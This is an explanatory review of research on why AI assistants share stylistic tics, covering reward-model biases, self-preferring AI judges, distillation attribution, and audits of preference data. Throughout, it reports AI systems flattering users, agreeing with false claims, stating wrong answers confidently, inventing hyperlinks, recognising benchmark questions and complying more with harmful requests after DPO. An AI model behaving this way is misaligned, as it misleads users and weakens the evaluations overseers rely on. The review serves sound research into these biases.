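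Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn such preferences from the model-written answers in their training data. The DeBERTa reward model can't have learned to favour Qwen2.5's style from Qwen2.5's own answers, because it dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Qwen2.5 may write like older assistants whose answers were in the data, or it may be better than the rest of the panel at predicting good answers. The test didn't hold quality constant, so it can't separate a preference for style from a preference for quality.

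The same researchers had reduced length bias by removing one direction from a reward model's activations, but they argue that this can't work for style because style is entangled with content. They tested how well a linear classifier could separate two groups of texts using the activations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.84 and 1.00 for length but only 0.66 to 0.85 for style, so no single direction fully captured the style difference. After they removed the best direction, a new classifier scored only 0.53 to 0.62 for style, so a second linear correction could remove little more. Any remaining bias would have to take a more complicated form. However, the researchers don't report the rewards after a linear correction for style, so its failure is an inference.

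### Do AI judges favour their own prose?

If every company used its own model as the judge, each judge's preference for its own prose would push the companies' assistants apart. Assistants would become more alike if many developers used the same judge, or if different judges favored model-written text in general.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models favour model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own, which supports the idea that they share a taste. It also reviews earlier results, which conflict. When 20 model judges compared answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. In another experiment, rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, so style accounted for a good part of it.

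Some of the clearest evidence for self-preference comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer, so that a judge isn't counted as biased just because its answer is good. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even when it wasn't told who had written it. Judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much. This bias may come partly from agreement about medicine, because a model that favours a treatment when answering will tend to favour it when judging too.

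Familiarity, the usual explanation for self-preference, seems to be incomplete. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own answers with other models' answers that were equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio (1 means no bias) was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a health benchmark. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which tested judges on answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between how surprising an answer was and how much the judge preferred it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored selections that carried no stylistic clues to the model that made them. Their self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections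 and the severity of each judge.

### Training on another model's answers

Sun and colleagues tested whether imitation makes models write alike by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5 percent to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. This training used no rater, reward model or judge, though ChatGPT had already been through preference training.

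In the reverse experiment, researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. In these experiments, the source of the fine-tuning answers affected style far more than the choice of base model did. Two developers who train on answers from the same assistant should therefore expect similar tics, even if they share nothing else.

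Such similarities don't show which model learned from which. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of their classifier's training data, it attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. But the classifier had to choose one of five other models, with no "none of these" option. It also attributed 55.9 percent of ChatGPT's answers to Microsoft's Phi-4, which was released after GPT-4o, so GPT-4o can't have learned from it.

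### From shared phrases to family trees

Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* is software that arranges models in a tree according to the words and phrases they overuse. *Slop* is a common insult for repetitive AI prose. *Antislop* (2025), which Paech co-wrote, describes how to make a "slop fingerprint", a list of the 120 words that a model overuses most compared with people, along with its most overused two- and three-word phrases. A pattern counts only if it appears in answers to at least three prompts, so that one character's name in one story doesn't distort the result. The software then groups models with similar lists, and can use a program that biologists wrote to reconstruct evolution.

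This kind of tree is useful for showing which models resemble each other, but it can mislead about which models descend from which. The method will produce a tree for any set of models, including unrelated ones whose raters had similar tastes. A biologist who compared only wings would similarly group bats with birds. Language models can also learn from several teacher models at once, which a tree can't show.

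In 2026, researchers tested whether a model's text can identify its teacher, though neither of the main tests used Paech's lists. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 24 small students on answers from three known teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. They then tried to pick each student's teacher from four candidates by comparing phrases in the students' and candidates' answers. This worked every time when the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B, a third of the time for Qwen3 8B, and never for GPT-OSS 120B. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

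Measuring how the student had changed worked much better. Rawat and colleagues calculated how much more probable each candidate teacher's answers were under the student than under an earlier version of it. Suppose a student assigns high probability to both Llama's and GPT-OSS's answers, but its earlier version already did so for Llama's. Only the probability of GPT-OSS's answers has risen much, so GPT-OSS is the more likely teacher. This method identified the right teacher for every student, but it requires access to the models' probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which outsiders often lack.

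Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, used only models' current answers to infer which model a student had been trained to imitate. They replaced each word with its part of speech and counted sequences of three to five of these tags. To discount the style that all assistants share, they checked whether the student's answers resembled a candidate teacher's more than the other candidates' answers did. They tried this on 12 public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had since trained these models further, using no more of R1's answers for ten of the models.

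The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models, with both mathematical and conversational prompts, and did not identify R1 for the two base models before distillation. An earlier grammatical classifier without this correction identified R1 for nine of the 12 with mathematical prompts but only one with conversational prompts. Grammar learned by imitation can evidently survive later preference training and reinforcement learning. But all 12 models had the same teacher, and Jang and colleagues warn that successive releases of one model, or models distilled from each other, may be too similar to tell apart.

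A shared tic is stronger evidence of ancestry the rarer it is among unrelated models. If 80 percent of unrelated assistants overuse a certain word and 95 percent of a suspected teacher's students do, finding that tic in a new model raises the odds that it descends from that teacher by a factor of only about 1.2. If 2 percent of unrelated assistants have some odd habit and 60 percent of the students do, the factor is 30. Rawat and colleagues found such a habit in OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusual Unicode characters far more often than other models do. The characters persist in students, and it is hard to see why raters at several companies would each have developed a taste for them.

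Two models can share even a strange tic because they were trained on the same dataset, as may have happened with "Elias," without either learning from the other. A particular teacher model is a more likely source if the tic was absent from the student's earlier version, appeared during SFT, and came with many other changes toward the teacher's style. A shared preference is more likely if preference training strengthens the tic in models without a common teacher, and if people prefer responses with the tic to otherwise identical ones and reward models trained on different data score them higher. Elaborate formatting comes closest to meeting the conditions for a shared preference, while the evidence for single words such as "delve" falls well short.

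## Do hedges, confident phrasing and praise reveal biases that affect accuracy?

Hedges reveal the clearest bias affecting accuracy. Recent reward models usually score a wrong answer higher when it sounds certain than when it sounds doubtful, so training an assistant on their scores can make it sound surer than it should. Praise is a weaker clue, because a model can flatter users without accepting their mistakes, and vice versa.

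### Caveats and hedges

A useful hedge, such as "I think it's Nouakchott", appears more often when the model is likely to be wrong, so it helps the reader judge how far to trust the answer. Formulaic caveats such as "Consider asking a local expert" don't help with this, because they depend on the topic and appear whatever the model knows. Researchers call the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right *calibration*.

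In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and found a caveat in 91 percent of the answers. The figure was 94 percent when the user claimed to be a physician and 90 percent when the user claimed to be a pharmacology researcher. Many of these caveats were probably warranted, but because they appear in about nine out of ten answers, readers can't use them to tell which answers to doubt.

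The researchers also asked 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Errors rose from 39 to 52 percent of attempted answers, but the wording gave little sign that the models were guessing. They hedged in 27 percent of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22 percent of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be chance. Overall, 75.3 percent of wrong answers had no hedge.

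Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 percent, but hedges were too rare to help much in spotting errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, someone judging by wording alone would pick out the wrong one about 56 percent of the time. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

A model can include many caveats and still be overconfident, because it warns about the subject but states claims that might be false without qualification.

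### "I'm not entirely sure"

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage this, using the five they had tested for length. They wrote each answer in two ways, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U the added hedge, a reward model that knows the subject should rank the four versions like this:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

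The table shows results averaged over four sets of questions, before and after the researchers applied a correction to each reward model. A negative loss means that hedging the correct answer raised accuracy.

| Reward model | Preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer: before | After | Accuracy lost when the correct answer had a hedge: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |
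| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |

Before the correction, all five reward models usually preferred the direct version of a wrong answer, except on a set called PlausibleQA, where AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version 62.6 percent of the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, although Fein and colleagues write this as "22.6%". A reward model that was right 76 percent of the time would therefore fall to about 53 percent, whereas losing 22.6 percent of its accuracy would leave it at about 59 percent.

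A reward model's preference for bold type may do little harm if the answer is sound. Its penalty for hedging, however, makes it score false answers above true ones. The penalty also rewards an assistant for dropping hedges from every answer, since the direct version usually scores higher whether or not it is right.

As they had done for padding, the researchers removed the direction in each reward model's activations that separates hedged from direct answers. This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 percent.

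The correction also weakened a preference worth keeping. On questions that the four newer reward models got right, they preferred the direct version of the correct answer, as the ideal ranking requires, 95 to 99 percent of the time before the correction but only 63 to 72 percent afterwards. Still, their preference now depended more on whether they got the question right. On questions they got wrong, they preferred the direct version only 33 to 48 percent of the time after the correction.

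This test used one blunt hedge at the start of short answers, and a milder "probably" might be penalized less. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. They measured how well each reward model's preferred label correlated with its success in picking the correct answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confident labels had evidently contained information about whether it could pick the correct answer.

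### Earlier evidence from raters and reward models

The penalty goes back at least to the DeBERTa reward model from 2023. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used this model to score different openings to answers about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. DeBERTa lost the least accuracy of the five models in the later test, but it was also the least accurate to begin with.

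Zhou and colleagues then searched the preference datasets behind this reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of chosen answers and 5.02 percent of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95 percent versus 2.72 percent). According to the researchers, raters preferred plain statements to expressions of certainty and were biased against doubt. The comparison didn't hold accuracy constant, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse.

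A plain statement, with no expression of certainty, is enough to mislead people. In another experiment, 25 Americans saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. They relied on hedged statements only about 10 percent of the time. Training that only removes hedges therefore makes wrong answers more persuasive.

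A few overconfident answers can also make people's later decisions worse. In a 50-round version of the game, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers early on and then used its hedges reliably. Participants made the right decision in 86 percent of the reliable rounds, compared with 98 percent for people whose AI had been too doubtful at first.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained with RLHF or DPO mostly gave high ratings, while the SFT versions they started from used more of the scale. The researchers then attached high or low confidence ratings at random to identical answers. Two reward models consistently scored answers higher when they carried the high rating, both for answers that raters had originally chosen and for those they had rejected. Because only the rating differed, this experiment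 isolates the effect of confidence, which Zhou and colleagues' counts can't do.

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs. One trains the reward model on extra pairs, in which high confidence wins when attached to a chosen answer and loses when attached to a rejected one. The other adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + 2\,(r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the confidence rating, from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0 and the model rates its confidence at 0.9, an answer with a reward of 1.5 gains 0.4, while one with a reward of 0.5 loses 0.4. The model does best if it gives a high confidence rating only when it expects an above-average reward.

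On one set of mathematics problems, the first repair reduced the average gap between Llama 3 8B's confidence and its accuracy by 6.44 points, compared with standard training. Accuracy rose by 2.73 points. But both methods use raters' preferences or reward model scores as a stand-in for the truth. If a reward model gives a high score to a persuasive wrong answer, the second method increases the assistant's reward for expressing confidence in it.

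### Do the hedging words mean anything?

Ending the penalty would help readers only if "probably" and "perhaps" reflected different amounts of doubt. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told each model to hedge when it was uncertain, then asked the same question several more times. If a model writes "I think the treaty dates from 1648" and eight of ten further answers don't contradict it, its confidence in that sentence is 0.8. Averaging these scores over every sentence with "I think" gives the model's average confidence when it uses that phrase.

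Models' average confidence was similar for different hedges, and it changed with the task. For GPT-5, a hedge's average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within about 0.11 on the same task, but only to within 0.26 on other tasks. For most models, the order of hedges by average confidence was fairly consistent across tasks, but much of that consistency came from including sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left those sentences out. Readers can therefore learn much more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses. Whether it hedges is still an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a model that repeats the same mistake every time can count as confident.

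Post-training doesn't always make stated confidence less accurate. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of models' stated confidence but worsened that of their internal probabilities. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training, which comes later. The two results can both hold if instruction tuning teaches models to state their confidence more accurately and preference training then makes them state higher confidence.

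### Praise that ignores merit

Counting compliments doesn't show whether users deserved them. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much praise each contribution deserved, based on its quality and what could be expected of the user, and subtracted this from the praise the model gave. "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but it is excessive for an engineer who has solved the same one. The estimates of deserved praise rely on the researchers' own labels, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed with those labels only moderately.

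Among the four tested models, the share of answers with excessive praise ranged from 12.0 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 32.3 percent (DeepSeek V4 Flash). The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude's was 41.9 percent for moral reasoning and 0.3 percent for chemistry. Asking "What do you think?" raised Qwen3 30B's rate from 20.4 to 37.7 percent.

The models' praise depended only weakly on merit. For GPT-5.4, the most deserving tenth of cases merited about 200 times as much praise as the least deserving tenth, but received only about four times as much. A compliment from such a model is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the user's work.

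Some compliments are also false statements. When a therapist gave a shallow reason for a moral judgement, Claude called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". That misleads anyone who wanted to know whether the argument was good. "Great question!" is less serious, because it makes no claim about the user's beliefs or the answer that follows.

### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

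An answer that agrees with the user can get high ratings even when it is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied preference data and five assistants, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, answers that match a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and training a model to get those ratings can make it less truthful.

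OpenAI had this problem with a GPT-4o update that it released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI traced the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, perhaps before finding out whether the advice was good.

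Before the launch, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers had instructions to examine tone and style, but none explicitly about sycophancy. Some of them found the model slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway after users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. These tests had the same weakness as the thumbs-up signal, because both measured what users liked.

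People can prefer an assistant that makes them behave worse. In three experiments with 2,405 participants (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026, as described by Wu and colleagues), validating advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. They still rated the validating assistants higher and trusted them more.

### Praise and agreement inside the model

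*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flattery and false agreement are one fault, as the GPT-4o episode might suggest, by looking inside several open models. The researchers wrote prompts such as "I believe 18−12 = 5" and paired them with answers that agreed or disagreed, with or without a compliment. They included only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, so that an inability to answer couldn't explain agreement with a false claim.

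Agreeing with true claims, agreeing with false claims and giving praise each corresponded to a direction in the activations. In Qwen3 30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers but separated in the middle layers. The praise direction had little in common with either at any depth.

The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations as it answered. Averaged over the layers, strengthening the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other behaviours by at most 1.0. Strengthening the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4. The effects were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where changing the rate of praise by 38.8 points also changed the rate of another behaviour by 7.9.

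A developer could therefore reduce praise and barely change false agreement. On a harder set of questions that people often get wrong, 49.8 percent of Qwen3 30B's outputs agreed with misinformation from the user. Applying the praise direction on these questions had no measurable effect on agreement.

Praise and agreement can have separate directions and still occur together in practice. The researchers varied them independently in their examples, but ordinary training may reward both at once, as the GPT-4o update seems to have done. Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when users expressed sadness. Examples of warmth may teach a model to defer to people as well as to speak kindly,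 so a change in tone is a good reason to test for changes in accuracy.

### "You're absolutely right"

Unlike "Great question!", this phrase expresses agreement with a claim, so it is a fault only when the user is wrong. Suppose users are right 80 percent of the time, and an assistant writes the phrase in 90 percent of those cases and in half of the others. Only about 12 percent of its uses would then endorse a mistake, even though the assistant endorses half of all mistakes. Counting the phrase would not reveal this problem, and banning it would not fix it, since the assistant could endorse the same error by writing "Yes, the answer is 5".

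Fein and colleagues measured reward models' preference for agreement by adding a suggestion to each question ("I think the answer is…") and having the models score plain answers. On questions that a model got right without the suggestion, it preferred the answer that matched a wrong suggestion between 24 percent (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63 percent (DeBERTa) of the time. The rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B was 58 percent, so the problem isn't limited to old reward models.

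Removing a single direction, which had worked for hedges, didn't solve this, because it made the reward model less likely to accept users' correct answers as well as their wrong ones. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of accepting wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But where the model had been wrong and the user was right, its rate of accepting the user's answer fell from 57.0 to 16.8 percent.

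A narrower change to a language model itself looks more promising. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a few early attention heads, which pass information between words, carry the user's opinion to the point where the model begins its answer. They did this however the user phrased the opinion. Disabling these heads substantially reduced sycophantic agreement and left factual accuracy largely intact.

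## What else do the preference data behind the tics teach?

Preference data that make a model format its answers more heavily can also lead it to refuse fewer harmful requests and to flatter people who ask about physics. Researchers have found such effects without having to suspect them first. It is much less clear whether the stylistic and more serious effects share a cause.

### Finding differences that nobody suspected

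The researchers who counted "not X but Y" in chosen and rejected answers had to think of the phrase beforehand. An open-ended audit has to reduce thousands of answer pairs to a short list of differences without anyone specifying them in advance.

Many auditors use a *sparse autoencoder*. Each number in a model's activations is usually involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations from a set of *features*, using only a few at a time. This restriction tends to produce features that a person can recognise and name, such as emojis or refusals. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied the tool to a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find what raised or lowered its scores.

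Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, applied it to the preference data themselves. They converted the two answers in each pair into embeddings, $e_A$ and $e_B$, and trained the autoencoder on the difference:

$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction that represents feature j, and $z_j$ is how much more of that feature answer A has than answer B. On average, only four of the 32 $z_j$ values are nonzero. If A is full of headings and B is a polite refusal, $z_j$ might be 2 for formatting, −3 for refusing, and zero for almost every other feature.

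A language model then read five pairs with a high value for a feature and proposed a description of it. Another model used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if those labels correlated significantly with the feature's values. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

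The features predict people's choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for reward models trained on the same data. The gap was much larger on HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, where the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. Most of what that reward model learned isn't captured by the named features, so an audit like this can miss a bias.

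### What people chose in different datasets

Movva and colleagues audited seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results for five of them. Each number is the change in an answer's win rate when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
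| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Generic closing question ("Anything else?") | +8 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
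| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

Annotators across datasets tend to prefer structured formatting, though individuals differ. In Community Alignment, where annotators discussed their values with a model, an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs to lists. A reward model trained on everyone's choices together would still score lists higher for those people.

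Most of the other preferences appear in only one dataset or conflict between datasets. To compare them, the researchers had GPT-5 mini look for the same features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit's users favoured answers that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators rejected them. A developer who mixes these datasets trains the model on contradictory preferences about tone, and the proportions of the mixture may determine which one it learns.

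How the answers were produced also limits what a dataset can teach. If both answers in every pair open with "Great question!", the annotators' choices can't show whether they like the phrase. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, which often differed in style or in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment's came from a single model told to write four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in subject matter.

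Even a strong preference can be easy to misread. The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects a dislike of irrelevant answers rather than hostility to environmentalism. Most of the annotators (75 percent) describe themselves as politically centre or left, and the examples suggest that relevance was the problem. When someone asked how to build a website as a beginner, the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A reward model could nonetheless learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

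### Votes against refusals

The strongest preference in Arena's data was against refusals. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often written the unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures a fixed list of traits, likewise found that Arena's general votes did little to encourage less harmful answers or ethical considerations, unlike choices in PRISM and another dataset, MultiPref.

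Movva and colleagues trained reward models on these votes. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25 percent, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9 percent because it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. After the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, a model trained on the changed votes scored 46.2 percent. Scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

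The 37-point gain probably overstates the harm those votes did, because reversing a label trains the model toward the opposite preference instead of just removing the original one. The gain still shows that a small part of the data can have a large effect on which responses a reward model rates as safe. Reversing the same 1,000 votes also changed Arena's own ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

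### From differences in the data to changes in the model

An audit of preference data produces only predictions about training. Bhalla and colleagues tested such predictions on Dolci, the data collection used to post-train Olmo 3. Dolci's preference data contains 259,922 pairs.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT examples and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's internal activity. An autoencoder with that many features can split one idea into dozens of narrow ones, so they combined features that tended to occur together into 814 groups. They also sorted the answer pairs into 512 clusters by content, ignoring which answer was preferred. Two pairs with graphic content would be in the same cluster even if the refusal was preferred in only one of them.

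For each cluster, they measured how much more often a group of features appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones, then subtracted the corresponding difference for the rest of the dataset. The subtraction matters because chosen answers may be longer and so contain more of nearly everything. They kept a result only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data.

A second audit began by finding groups of prompts on similar subjects, such as speculative physics, then examined what distinguished the chosen answers within each group.

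The researchers then trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The first audit's predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much different feature groups changed (an R² of 0.9). The second audit's predictions had an R² of 0.58. Many of its prompt groups contained only about 260 pairs, or 0.1 percent of the data, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

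An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable to the audit because the prompts came from Dolci itself and the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements. This test can't show how far the changes extend to unfamiliar prompts, so the researchers used separate benchmarks and questions to examine that.

### Formatting, refusals and physics

DPO on Dolci increased the model's use of bold type, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables. The first audit had also found many pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. On outside benchmarks, the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before. The same happened with two Olmo models and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Tulu 3's preference data. This fits Movva and colleagues' audit of the Tulu 3 data, in which answers that complied with requests that violated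 content guidelines had a win rate ten points higher than refusals.

The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which was an improvement. These included requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. DPO seems to have made the models less inclined to refuse in general. A developer who looked only at harmless requests would have seen a more helpful assistant.

The second audit found narrower problems. After DPO, the model praised users more when answering speculative physics questions, and in one example it adopted the user's framing instead of correcting it. But the model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy after SFT, and DPO changed the score only slightly. Beyond the physics examples, the researchers found few clearly sycophantic answers in the preference data. In another study, DPO made Olmo 3 much more sycophantic, so the general effect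 may depend on the model or the test.

The model also became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, which makes its benchmark scores less trustworthy. It added more hyperlinks to answers about sensitive subjects, and when the researchers inspected these links, almost all were invented. The extra links matter more than a formatting habit, because someone looking for help with a personal crisis would find that they lead nowhere.

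### Goblins planted on purpose

To test ways of stopping a model from learning a habit, Bhalla and colleagues needed habits whose source they knew, so they planted cheerfulness, formality and the other traits mentioned earlier. One of the five was "Goblin Weave", working goblins into explanations.

When asked to explain the disease sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, the trained model described "tiny, sneaky goblins" making clumps in the lungs. It mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of benchmark tasks, most of which tested logic and problem solving.

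The researchers tried four ways of suppressing the traits during DPO:

- *Token filtering* leaves the words that express the trait out of training.
- *Reward shaping* subtracts a penalty from the reward, giving $r' = r - \lambda s$, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty.
- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to show the trait, such as a request for goblin metaphors. The model can then treat the goblins as obedience to that instruction, which the developers remove after training.
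- *Activation steering* pushes the model's internal activity toward the trait during training, so that the model has less to gain from learning it.

All four could reduce the planted traits, though token filtering worked less well for traits such as formality, which are spread over a whole answer. The researchers already knew what they had planted, so these experiments tested only the repairs and didn't show whether the audits would have found the goblins.

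### Blocking one habit and losing the others

Natural habits were harder to isolate. Bhalla and colleagues write the best policy under a KL penalty as a sum with a separate term for each concept that the reward favours:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

Here $c_i$ measures how strongly answer y shows concept i, and K depends only on the prompt. If bold type and tables were independent concepts, a developer could remove the term for bold type without changing the term for tables.

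The researchers tried this with the five formatting habits that DPO had increased. In each training run they targeted one habit, then counted all five in the finished model's answers. Reward shaping and token filtering were best at bringing formatting back toward its post-SFT level, usually with little loss of general ability. But every method also tended to reduce the other habits, often strongly.

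There are at least three possible reasons. The model may have a general idea of a "formatted answer", so that learning less of one habit means learning less of the rest. Bhalla and colleagues favour this explanation. The habits may also occur in the same answers, in which case discarding answers with bold type also discards many of the tables. Finally, some of the classifiers trained to recognise one habit seemed to respond to any formatting, so they could have been suppressing tables directly.

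Intervening on single features from a sparse autoencoder affected the other habits less, which suggests that the habits are at least partly separable. But it also reduced overall formatting less, so the smaller side effects may only reflect a weaker intervention.

Attempts to block the narrower behaviours mostly failed. Interventions lowered the average amount of flattery in physics answers, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only the reduction in invented links was significant. Penalising sycophancy in general lowered it only to about its level after SFT, and a very large penalty made the model worse at other tasks. DPO could add little to the sycophancy SFT had already taught, so correcting DPO could remove little of it.

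### A shared cause or only a shared dataset?

Two biases in one dataset may be independent or share a cause. For example, a dataset of 10,000 answer pairs might include 3,000 about cooking in which the chosen answer has more bold type, and 500 about weapons in which the chosen answer complies with a dangerous request. If different judges labelled the two groups for different reasons, the biases are independent, and removing the cooking pairs would not reduce the bias toward dangerous compliance. But if one large model that formats heavily and seldom refuses wrote all 3,500 chosen answers, the biases have a common cause, and replacing that model would reduce both.

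Comparing chosen and rejected answers would give the same result in both cases. Changing the suspected cause and then measuring both biases tells the cases apart.

Nobody has reported such a test for formatting and safety in Dolci. When Bhalla and colleagues blocked a formatting habit, they measured the other formatting habits and general ability, but not refusals or flattery. Their results show that one dataset teaches all of these things. There is evidence of a closer link only among the formatting habits, and some of it could be explained by blocking methods that affect more than the habit they target.

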